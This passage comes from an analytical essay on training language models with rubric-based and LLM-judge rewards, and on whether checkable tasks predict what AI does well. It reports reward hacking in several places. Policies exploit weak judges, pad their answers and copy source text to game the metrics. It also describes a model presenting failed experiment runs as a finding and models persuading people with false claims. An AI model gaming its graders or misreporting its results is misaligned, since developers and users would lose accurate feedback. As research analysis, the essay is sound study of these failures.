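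A gate gives no extra protection on tasks that the agent has mastered, because every attempt passes it. The developer could leave out groups in which every attempt passes, but the agent would then get little training in tone on those tasks. The bonus for relevant replies that Yoon and colleagues added to their checks also involved a trade-off.

What the gate covers may matter more than the exact weights. If it covers only the database, an agent that falsely promises the money tomorrow passes and may then earn a higher tone score than an honest one. For 30 of its tasks, ThinkingBox adds a yes-or-no question about the agent's reply, and the attempt fails if the answer is wrong. In Microsoft's example, the agent may need to tell a hotel guest that a room preference depends on availability. For the lamp, the question could be whether the reply gives the ten-day limit and avoids suggesting an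 earlier date. A language model still has to answer the question, but people can audit its answer far more easily than a score for patience, because the answer depends on a fact the retailer knows.

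## Can taste be turned into criteria that a machine can check?

Asking whether a reply gives the ten-day limit turns a small part of customer service into a question with a definite answer. The retailer could write more questions like it, such as whether the reply apologises, says what happens next and avoids blaming the customer. These questions would form a rubric, and a language model can mark replies against it at little cost. If the rubric captured everything that makes a reply good, developers could train models on matters of taste almost as they train them on code.

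### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this at the data company Scale AI. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, and another copy on about 20,000 scientific ones. The method works as follows:

1. For each question, a stronger language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
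2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program combines the judge's decisions into a reward, and GRPO updates the policy.

The simplest way to combine them is a weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. An answer earns the pitfall weight by avoiding the pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a special case of this formula, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check exactly.

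Suppose the retailer writes a rubric for the message that confirms the lamp refund, and the policy produces a short reply and a padded one:

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the refund can take up to ten working days | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Does not promise an earlier date | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Apologises for the delay | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what causes delays | 0.7 | No | Yes |
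| Says how to contact the shop | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Offers further help | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.6 ÷ 3.9 = 0.67 | 3.9 ÷ 3.9 = 1.00 |

The short reply is 30 words long and tells this customer everything they need to know. The padded one is 250 words long, doesn't mention the ten-day limit until the fifth paragraph, and wrongly says that the kettle is delayed too. If a group of eight attempts contains four of each, GRPO gives every padded reply an advantage of +1 and every short reply an advantage of −1.

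The judge in this example made no mistakes, but the rubric has no criterion for length or for false statements about other orders. Adding an optional criterion for brevity would narrow the gap, but the padded reply would still win, 0.93 to 0.69. Brevity would need a weight above 1.3 to reverse the order, which is more than the weight for telling the customer when the money will arrive.

The last two criteria also overlap, so one sentence about the help desk can satisfy both. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists redundancy among the common faults of model-written rubrics, along with gaps in coverage and criteria that reward the opposite of what people prefer.

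Even so, rubrics helped. Gunjal and colleagues compared them with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

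The multiple-choice result is smaller but more convincing, because HealthBench resembles the training reward. Both score answers with rubrics and use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A further experiment on HealthBench shows that the rubric was not the only thing that helped. Training on a plain rating gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer, with no rubric, raised it to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Using the reference answer to write the rubric gave 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. The reference answer alone was therefore enough for about two-thirds of the improvement.

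*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a later experiment that extended the method to mixed training, using exact checks for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions. The mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

### What judges get wrong

A rubric reward depends on the judge as well as the criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that strong judges agreed with human preferences in general chat more than 80% of the time. But judges that compare two answers can be swayed by which one comes first. They also favour text they wrote themselves, perhaps because it is familiar. And a judge can give the same verdict every time without agreeing much with people, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily right.

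Splitting quality into criteria gives a judge narrower questions, but the judge still gets many of them wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges marked chemistry answers and HealthBench conversations, and 70% to 80% of their verdicts were correct. Their accuracy was similar whether they considered one criterion at a time or the whole rubric together. At that rate, a judge would make about three mistakes on a rubric of twelve criteria. People without expertise may do no better. At the research organisation RAND, the best automatic grader with a single rubric matched a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost.

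As with faulty test suites, random mistakes would mostly slow training, while a policy can learn to exploit mistakes that follow a pattern. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) gives an example from systems that answer questions using documents they have looked up. These systems are commonly judged on whether their answers are faithful to the documents. Nagori trained models on simple word-overlap measures that approximate this and similar criteria, and the models learned to copy passages word for word.

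A copied passage is perfectly faithful, but it may not answer the question. On a set of medical research questions, the trained models stated a correct answer 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the original model. With a penalty on formatting, which developers often add to prevent gaming, nearly all of the output was copied text, compared with about a quarter when Nagori only cleaned up the outputs.

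### Scale's test of weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, is the most detailed study of how policies exploit rubrics. It distinguishes two ways a rubric score can rise without real improvement. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets the criteria, or the answer may meet them while getting worse in some way the rubric doesn't cover.

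They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones. For each subject they did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge, keeping everything else the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of each.

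Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were therefore false credit. The judge's scores kept rising, but the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score also fell, from a peak of 29.3% at step 200 to 27.7% at step 450, while the run with the strong judge reached 31.6%. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate, so the problem was not limited to small models.

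The false credit came from ordinary careless marking. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 53,000 cases of it. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, the judge gave credit for a claim the answer did not state. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the right claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

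The panel also consists of models and may be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and scientific experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's. The increase under the weak judge is harder to attribute to the panel's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, points out that a constant bias in either judge cannot make the gap between them widen during training. Each Scale setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages could vary.

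Calling three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy has learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but it cannot improve the reward.

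### What a stronger judge does not cure

To look for omissions in the rubric, the researchers asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training in two ways. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings out of 7 suggest why:

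| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100. They made more claims, and more of those claims were false. The rubrics encouraged this in the same way as the retailer's. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for things it should avoid. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while its score on the criteria for avoiding faults fell slightly.

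The imbalance probably exists because it is easier to list what a good answer includes than all the ways an answer can be bloated, misleading or beside the point. The experiment does not prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because nobody trained a second model on rubrics with more weight on faults. The HealthBench results are consistent with the imbalance being the cause. HealthBench rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, and on its questions the overall rating fell by 0.24 rather than 1.02. But the comparison is indirect, because the model had not trained on those questions.

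The judges without a rubric also had some criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A patient who wants every possibility covered might disagree. The fall in factual correctness is more worrying than the fall in conciseness, because few patients would accept more errors to get a longer answer.

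A stronger judge mostly fixes false credit, since it gives less of it and the problem stops growing. It only partly reduces the damage from omissions, and even a perfect judge would have given the retailer's padded reply full marks. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the trained models were still no better than the originals.

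### Fitting the rubric to expert writing

If nobody can list every fault in advance, a developer could instead start from good writing and find criteria that favour it. Researchers at Meta tried this on "slop", the common name for fluent but poor machine-written text. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had already tried to define slop by having expert writers mark the passages that bothered them. The Meta project used existing expert texts, so it needed no new marking.

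Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, first tested ordinary judges. They took well-written research papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 served as writers and judges. The judges preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Each judge saw every pair of sections in both orders, so a preference for whichever came first cannot explain the result. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

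These figures show a fault in the judges only if the original sections were better. That is a reasonable assumption for carefully chosen papers, but the researchers did not ask people to compare the originals with the replacements.

They then fitted the rubrics to the originals:

1. A set of general instructions tells a language model how to write a rubric for any given paper.
2. A judge uses the resulting rubrics to score the expert sections and the model's replacements.
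3. Another model sees the scores and the cases where the replacement won. It revises the instructions to favour the experts, for reasons of real quality and not superficial signs of who wrote the text.
4. The process repeats, and the researchers keep the best instructions.

They revised the instructions using eight papers and tested the revision on five others. On those five, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the expert sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections.

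The changes to the criteria explain much of this. The early rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. They rewarded a section that summarised the whole paper and penalised an expert for leaving details to later pages. The later rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose. Scale's medical rubrics had the same fault as Meta's early ones, although they judged a very different kind of writing. Models that write rubrics seem generally prone to this fault, and a developer can correct it by showing them examples.

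Next, Li and colleagues used the fitted rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, with GRPO. After training, they fitted new rubrics to whatever still distinguished its writing from the experts', and trained again. They set the human score at 10 on each set of rubrics and used GPT-5.6 as the judge, which had not been the judge in training:

| | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
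|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

One round of training raised the score on the rubrics it used but lowered it sharply on the second set, so fixing some problems made others worse. Training on both sets reversed that drop and also raised the score on the third set, which is the fairest test because the model had not trained on it. On that set, the final model tied with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model in general.

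Results for other kinds of writing varied. On continuing stories by published authors, the same Qwen model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above every leading model in the comparison. On sections of Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues say this was partly because the training judge was too weak to apply the rubrics well. In another test, an even smaller judge scored machine-written stories above human ones, even with the fitted criteria.

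There is little evidence from human readers. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original Qwen model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These margins are very unlikely to be luck, but all 38 judgements came from people who had worked on the method, and none compared the model with an expert or a leading commercial model. The results support the claim that training improved a mid-sized model's writing, but not what Jason Weston, one of the researchers, posted when Meta announced the work in September 2026: "Claim: we’ve solved the AI slop problem (!)" (quoted in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop*, 2026).

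Training also changed the model's style in ways that the rubric scores did not reveal. In stories, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human text, and it used about ten times as many semicolons as before. The researchers then wrote a program that measured sentence length, paragraphing, punctuation and similar features, and rewarded the model for matching the human text. Its average sentence shortened to about 20 words and its semicolon use returned to the human rate, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

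A program could check this part of style exactly, and checking it helped. But word counts don't show whether a long sentence is in the right place, so such checks can keep a model's style within the normal human range without making its writing good.

Fitting rubrics to experts also limits how far training can go. The criteria describe how experts' text differs from the current model's, so they can't identify text that would be better than both. Training stops when the judge can no longer distinguish the model's text from the expert's, even if a reader still can. AlphaZero had no such limit, because the rules of chess determine who won even when both players are better than any human.

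### A critic with an outside check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, avoid writing a full rubric at all. They train a second model, the critic, to find the weakest point in each answer, and something outside both models checks whether the critic is right. For a short biography, one round works like this:

1. The policy writes the biography.
2. The critic names one statement that is probably false.
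3. A validator checks that statement against Wikipedia.
4. If the statement is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is true, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.

One check can replace a long list of criteria if it tests the one the answer is most likely to fail, because an answer that fails any criterion doesn't meet them all. Suppose a biography contains 30 statements and one is false. Checking one statement at random would catch the error about 3% of the time. A critic that picks out the false statement half the time would catch it 15 times as often, still with one check.

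The method raised the share of correct statements from 65.3% to 88.9% when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight-sentence biographies. Training that checked every statement reached 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks. Training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. The method also worked for code, where the critic proposes a test that the program may fail. On code, the method slightly outperformed training on the full test suites, with about 192,000 test runs instead of 7.9 million.

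Two further experiments tested how much the method depends on the validator and the critic. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a smaller model ended up marginally less accurate than before training. When they kept the validator but stopped training the critic, accuracy rose to 82.5%, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept learning. But accuracy was higher partly because the model said less. Its biographies contained about 18 correct statements, compared with 20 before training and 22 with the learning critic. The percentage of correct statements is therefore also a proxy, and a model can score well on it by being cautious.

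*RLAC* suggests that the method might extend to writing stories, but tests it only on facts and code. In the retailer's case, the critic could object that a reply promises the refund tomorrow, and a program could compare that promise with the payment record. The critic could also object that the apology sounds insincere, but raising the objection doesn't provide a way to check it, because there is no record to consult. Another LLM would have to judge the objection, and the critic would then be rewarded for objections that this LLM tends to accept, whether or not a customer would agree.

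### Do the parts add up?

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is already enough to train superhuman writing, and that the only obstacle is the quality of the reward. On this view, taste seems uncheckable mainly because judges have been weak and rubrics crude. The results give this view some support. Stronger judges gave less false credit, expert examples corrected a systematic fault in the criteria, and a short program fixed a style problem the rubric had missed. A rubric also doesn't have to be complete from the start, as long as developers can find new faults faster than the policy can exploit them.

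A weighted sum scores each criterion separately, but the effect of one feature of a text often depends on another. Suppose the retailer's rubric gives points for a sincere apology and for a touch of humour. A reply with both earns the most, even though the joke may ruin the apology. The retailer can add a criterion against that combination, but twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody will write a criterion for each. Rubrics may still work, since most combinations do no harm, but the missing criteria are likely to concern how the parts fit together, which is much of what people mean by taste.

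A judge can take such combinations into account if it reads the whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall rating instead of adding up fixed weights. This is evidence against adding up separate scores, but not against using criteria. However, the retailer cannot see or correct how the judge weighs the criteria, and the reward again resembles the prediction of taste that rubrics were supposed to replace.

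Experiments by Scale and Meta gave conflicting results on whether a strong model can judge well without criteria. Without a rubric, Scale's panel noticed padding and errors that its rubrics had missed, while Meta's judges preferred the machine-written sections. The tasks differed, and Meta had held the length fixed, which removed the most obvious fault. The instructions also differed. Scale told its panel to look for padding and false claims, while Meta asked only which section was better. If the instructions explain the results, judges can apply a stated standard of taste fairly well but are much less reliable at supplying their own.

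Whether people can agree on such a standard depends on the subject. An abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup describes an experiment that gave LLM judges rubrics based on knowledge of each field. The judges agreed with each other 22% more in education and 27% more in academic work, but less in subjective fields. The researchers interpret the decrease as real differences of opinion that generic criteria had hidden. The judges might instead be worse at applying detailed criteria in those fields, and the abstract doesn't give enough information to tell.

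For the retailer, more detailed criteria would probably settle whether a reply explains the refund clearly. If customers disagree about whether the reply should open with an apology or with the date, more detailed criteria would not settle that, though the retailer can pick one and have a judge enforce it.

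## Does the divide predict what AI does well and badly?

If exact checks let developers turn computing power into skill, AI in late 2026 should be strongest on tasks where a program can grade the result and weaker where people have to judge it. Anyone can find examples that fit this prediction, so the most important cases are those where it could have failed or where another explanation fits equally well.

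### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics fits the prediction best, since a proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

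The largest single batch came from OpenAI in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Of these results, 63% solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

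AI made history in mathematics with a success rate of 6%, which would be too low for an employee to keep a job. That rate was enough because people can check the proofs and discard the failures. Checking therefore makes AI more useful in mathematics even if training on checkable problems has not improved the model's skill. We can't tell from the number of solved problems how much checking during training helped and how much checking afterwards did.

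Within mathematics, easier checking does not seem to predict more success for AI. Counterexamples, which disprove a general statement with a single case, are often much easier to check than long proofs, but they do not appear to make up an unusually large share of AI results. They made up 21% of OpenAI's batch. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This may be because checking either kind of result takes little effort compared with finding it.

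An exact check was also not enough by itself. Computers could check formal proofs decades before this wave began, but they lacked a source of plausible attempts until language models learned from an enormous amount of mathematical writing. The same problem arises in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails.

### Work that Epoch could not automate

The research group Epoch AI has tested the other half of the prediction on its own staff's work, which includes designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six newer models met the full standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2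 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included so much information that the point was hard to see. In the November tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poor judges of when their own work needs revising.

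One of the failures is harder to blame on a lack of checks. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models. A short program could have counted the empty answers, but GPT-6 Astra lacked the judgment to question its own set-up. A researcher needs that judgment even when every number in the experiment is easy to verify.

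The standard also makes the models' failure to meet it sound worse than their scores were. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten in only 14% of attempts. Epoch had also dropped a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. That was reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but it removed one of the models' successes from the results.

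The 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra only partly supports the prediction. The models' similar benchmark scores, mostly from work that is easy to grade, did not lead to similar performance on Epoch's tasks, which fits the prediction. But both models did the same tasks, so how checkable those tasks are cannot explain why one did so much better. Anthropic seems to have found a way to improve open-ended work that OpenAI had not found or had not used.

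Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite an evaluation in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. This is good evidence of a gap, but one round of evaluation cannot show whether the gap is growing.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, which is scored only by tests, the best rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. The gap between the two grew from about 21 percentage points to more than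 64, but the freelance rate grew about sixfold while the coding rate grew less than fourfold. Whether the gap widened therefore depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio, and the two records cover different periods.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, looks like a clear example of the divide. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects early reactions, which were mostly negative. It reports that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants and does more than the user asked. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model, he acknowledged "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

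Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of the strength. In this benchmark, a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave and complete their levels, and a program can count its successes and moves. Astra was the first model to score 100%, with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, below Claude Fable 5.2's 79%, so even an exact score depends on the set-up as well as the model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, suggests in an analysis of the earlier GPT-6 Astra that the adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as ChatGPT normally does. If that also holds for the new version, much of the 30-point difference comes from the software around the model.

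Mowshowitz also writes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. One would expect this after heavy training against LLM judges. But it is an inference from the model's behavior, and users could have the same complaint about a model with too little training in following vague requests.

On the alignment tasks in GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Astra scored 37.6%, about four times Fable 5.2's 9.3%. These tasks cover matters such as acting with permission. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked before acting and did not leak personal data. A grader can easily see whether a model asked for permission, but it is much harder to score whether the model understood why the user wanted the job done, which is what the complaints are about. A developer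 who measured only whether the model asked for permission would have believed that it was becoming much better behaved.

Other explanations also fit the case. OpenAI may have put less effort into making the model pleasant to use. Altman said the company would prioritise this in upcoming releases, which suggests that other goals came first in this one. Neglect can make a model unpleasant even if pleasantness is easy to score. Training may also have discouraged long outputs, since Altman praised the new models for using few tokens. If so, Astra may have learned to spend less effort on working out what a request meant, though nothing public confirms this.

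Comparisons with other models make it harder to treat Astra's faults as an unavoidable result of training on exact checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model's predecessor as the company's best yet at understanding users' intentions, so this ability can improve in one version and draw complaints in the next. In the month Astra came out, Anthropic announced that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than its predecessors (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Epoch's results also favour Fable. A model can evidently do well on difficult benchmarks and still be reasonably good at open-ended work.

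GPT-6 Astra's strengths are uneven even on work that programs can check. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first overall across 11 fields but calls it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor had the same weakness, but milder. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Both fields have objective checks, such as tests for software and proofs for mathematics, so the broad divide between checkable and uncheckable work would not have predicted this difference.

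### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI is better at persuasion than experts. The argument would predict that AI does badly at it, because persuasion seems to call for tact and a feel for the other person. In most of their experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change after a neutral chat.

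| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI, averaged over the first two studies | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and they earned more for persuading more people. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

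Much of the advantage came from speed. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Persuasion in this setting therefore depended less on delicate judgement, and more on having many facts ready, than one might have guessed.

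But speed does not explain everything. An AI that matches world-class debaters even when it writes as slowly as a person is very good at something most people would call a matter of judgement. Participants in the donation study also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings are weaker evidence than the donations, because people who have just been convinced may think better of their partner in every respect.

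Persuasion also differs from kindness because researchers can measure its result. A campaigner succeeds by changing someone's mind, much as a chess player succeeds by winning the game. One conversation gives a noisy measurement, because people's ratings drift for many reasons, but developers could average over many conversations. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts had been a 14-minute conversation with someone paid £12 an hour, the participants would have cost about £15 million. A leading lab could afford that, so persuasion is closer to a trainable task than it first appears.

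These experiments give no sign that anyone trained the models this way. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and told them in a prompt to persuade by providing information. The measurable result explains how the researchers could detect the skill, but not how the models acquired it. Results from an older model suggest that exact checks had little to do with it. *This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, before RLVR had its name. The model won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 participants.

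Ordinary text prediction exposes a model to a vast number of arguments, and RLHF may then have made it more convincing, because raters choose the answer that seems better to them, which will often be the more persuasive one. If so, the same process that leads models to flatter could also make them persuasive, which would mean that training on human judgement can produce an impressive skill without anyone specifically asking for it. Nobody tested this explanation in the debates or the policy conversations.

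Rewarding an AI for changing people's minds would also create problems. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied. True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, so the reward would not favor true ones. The effects also faded. Among participants contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. A reward based on the rating straight after the conversation would measure the immediate effect exactly but would be a poor guide to lasting opinion.

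### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Training with exact checks might also improve open-ended work indirectly. Dwarkesh Patel describes the hope that, by completing millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, a model will learn to recover from mistakes and keep making progress for weeks, even when the goal is ambiguous. It could then use those habits in politics or business, where no training environment exists. If so, more training on code and mathematics would eventually close the divide.

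Patel doubts that the skills carry over so widely, and cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when people use it with long ones. Patel reasons that if practice on short tasks does not fully prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks may not prepare it to build a company. Patel concedes that this may read too much into the remark, which was about text length, not judgement.

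Experiments that measured such effects had mixed results. R1's score on ArenaHard, which tests open-ended requests, fell by 3.8 points while training on reasoning raised its mathematics score. This was a small loss in a single training run, with a language model as the judge, but the labs hope for a gain. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training improved one model's performance on many other tasks and worsened another's.

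Skill may also transfer in the other direction, from tasks judged by taste to tasks with objective checks. After Ant Group trained a model on creative writing and emotional support, the model's AIME score rose and its programming score fell, each by about 4 points. If writing practice can raise one score and lower another by similar amounts, small changes after mathematics practice are weak evidence that a model's judgement has improved in general.

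Anthropic's work on cheating shows more clearly that training on code can change behaviour elsewhere. But the models carried over a willingness to behave badly rather than a skill, so we can't infer from this result whether a model that learns to debug patiently will also plan a business patiently. The result does make it less plausible that training on checkable tasks affects only those tasks.

The rise on the Remote Labor Index is consistent with the labs' hope, because people judged the work and the newer models had presumably had more training on checkable tasks. But the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better supporting software, and developers may have trained on similar projects directly, using rubrics or human ratings. Benchmark results on research taste are equally hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on TasteVal, which is meant to measure taste in choosing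 experiments, but Mowshowitz notes that it may instead measure experimental design and that some of the answers may have leaked. On Epoch's research tasks, models still struggled to identify the key findings. Any test of taste with an answer key tends to cover the part of taste that people can agree on in advance.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Even where AI does well at checkable work and badly at other work, something other than the check may explain the difference. Code and mathematics also have abundant written examples, large budgets and numerical scores that make progress easy to see.

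Models can become good at tasks that no program can grade if they have enough examples to imitate. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that companies have adopted AI mainly where they can check its output quickly, and lists summaries, images and code. A person can tell at a glance whether an image is acceptable, but no verifier could supply an exact reward for it. Summaries and images therefore support the view that people use AI more when they can check its output quickly, but not the view that AI is good only at tasks with exact checks. When AI operates websites, the results are easy to check, but there are fewer examples to imitate and attempts are harder to repeat. Progress on this was slow for a long time, though OpenAI reports a 72.6% success rate for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

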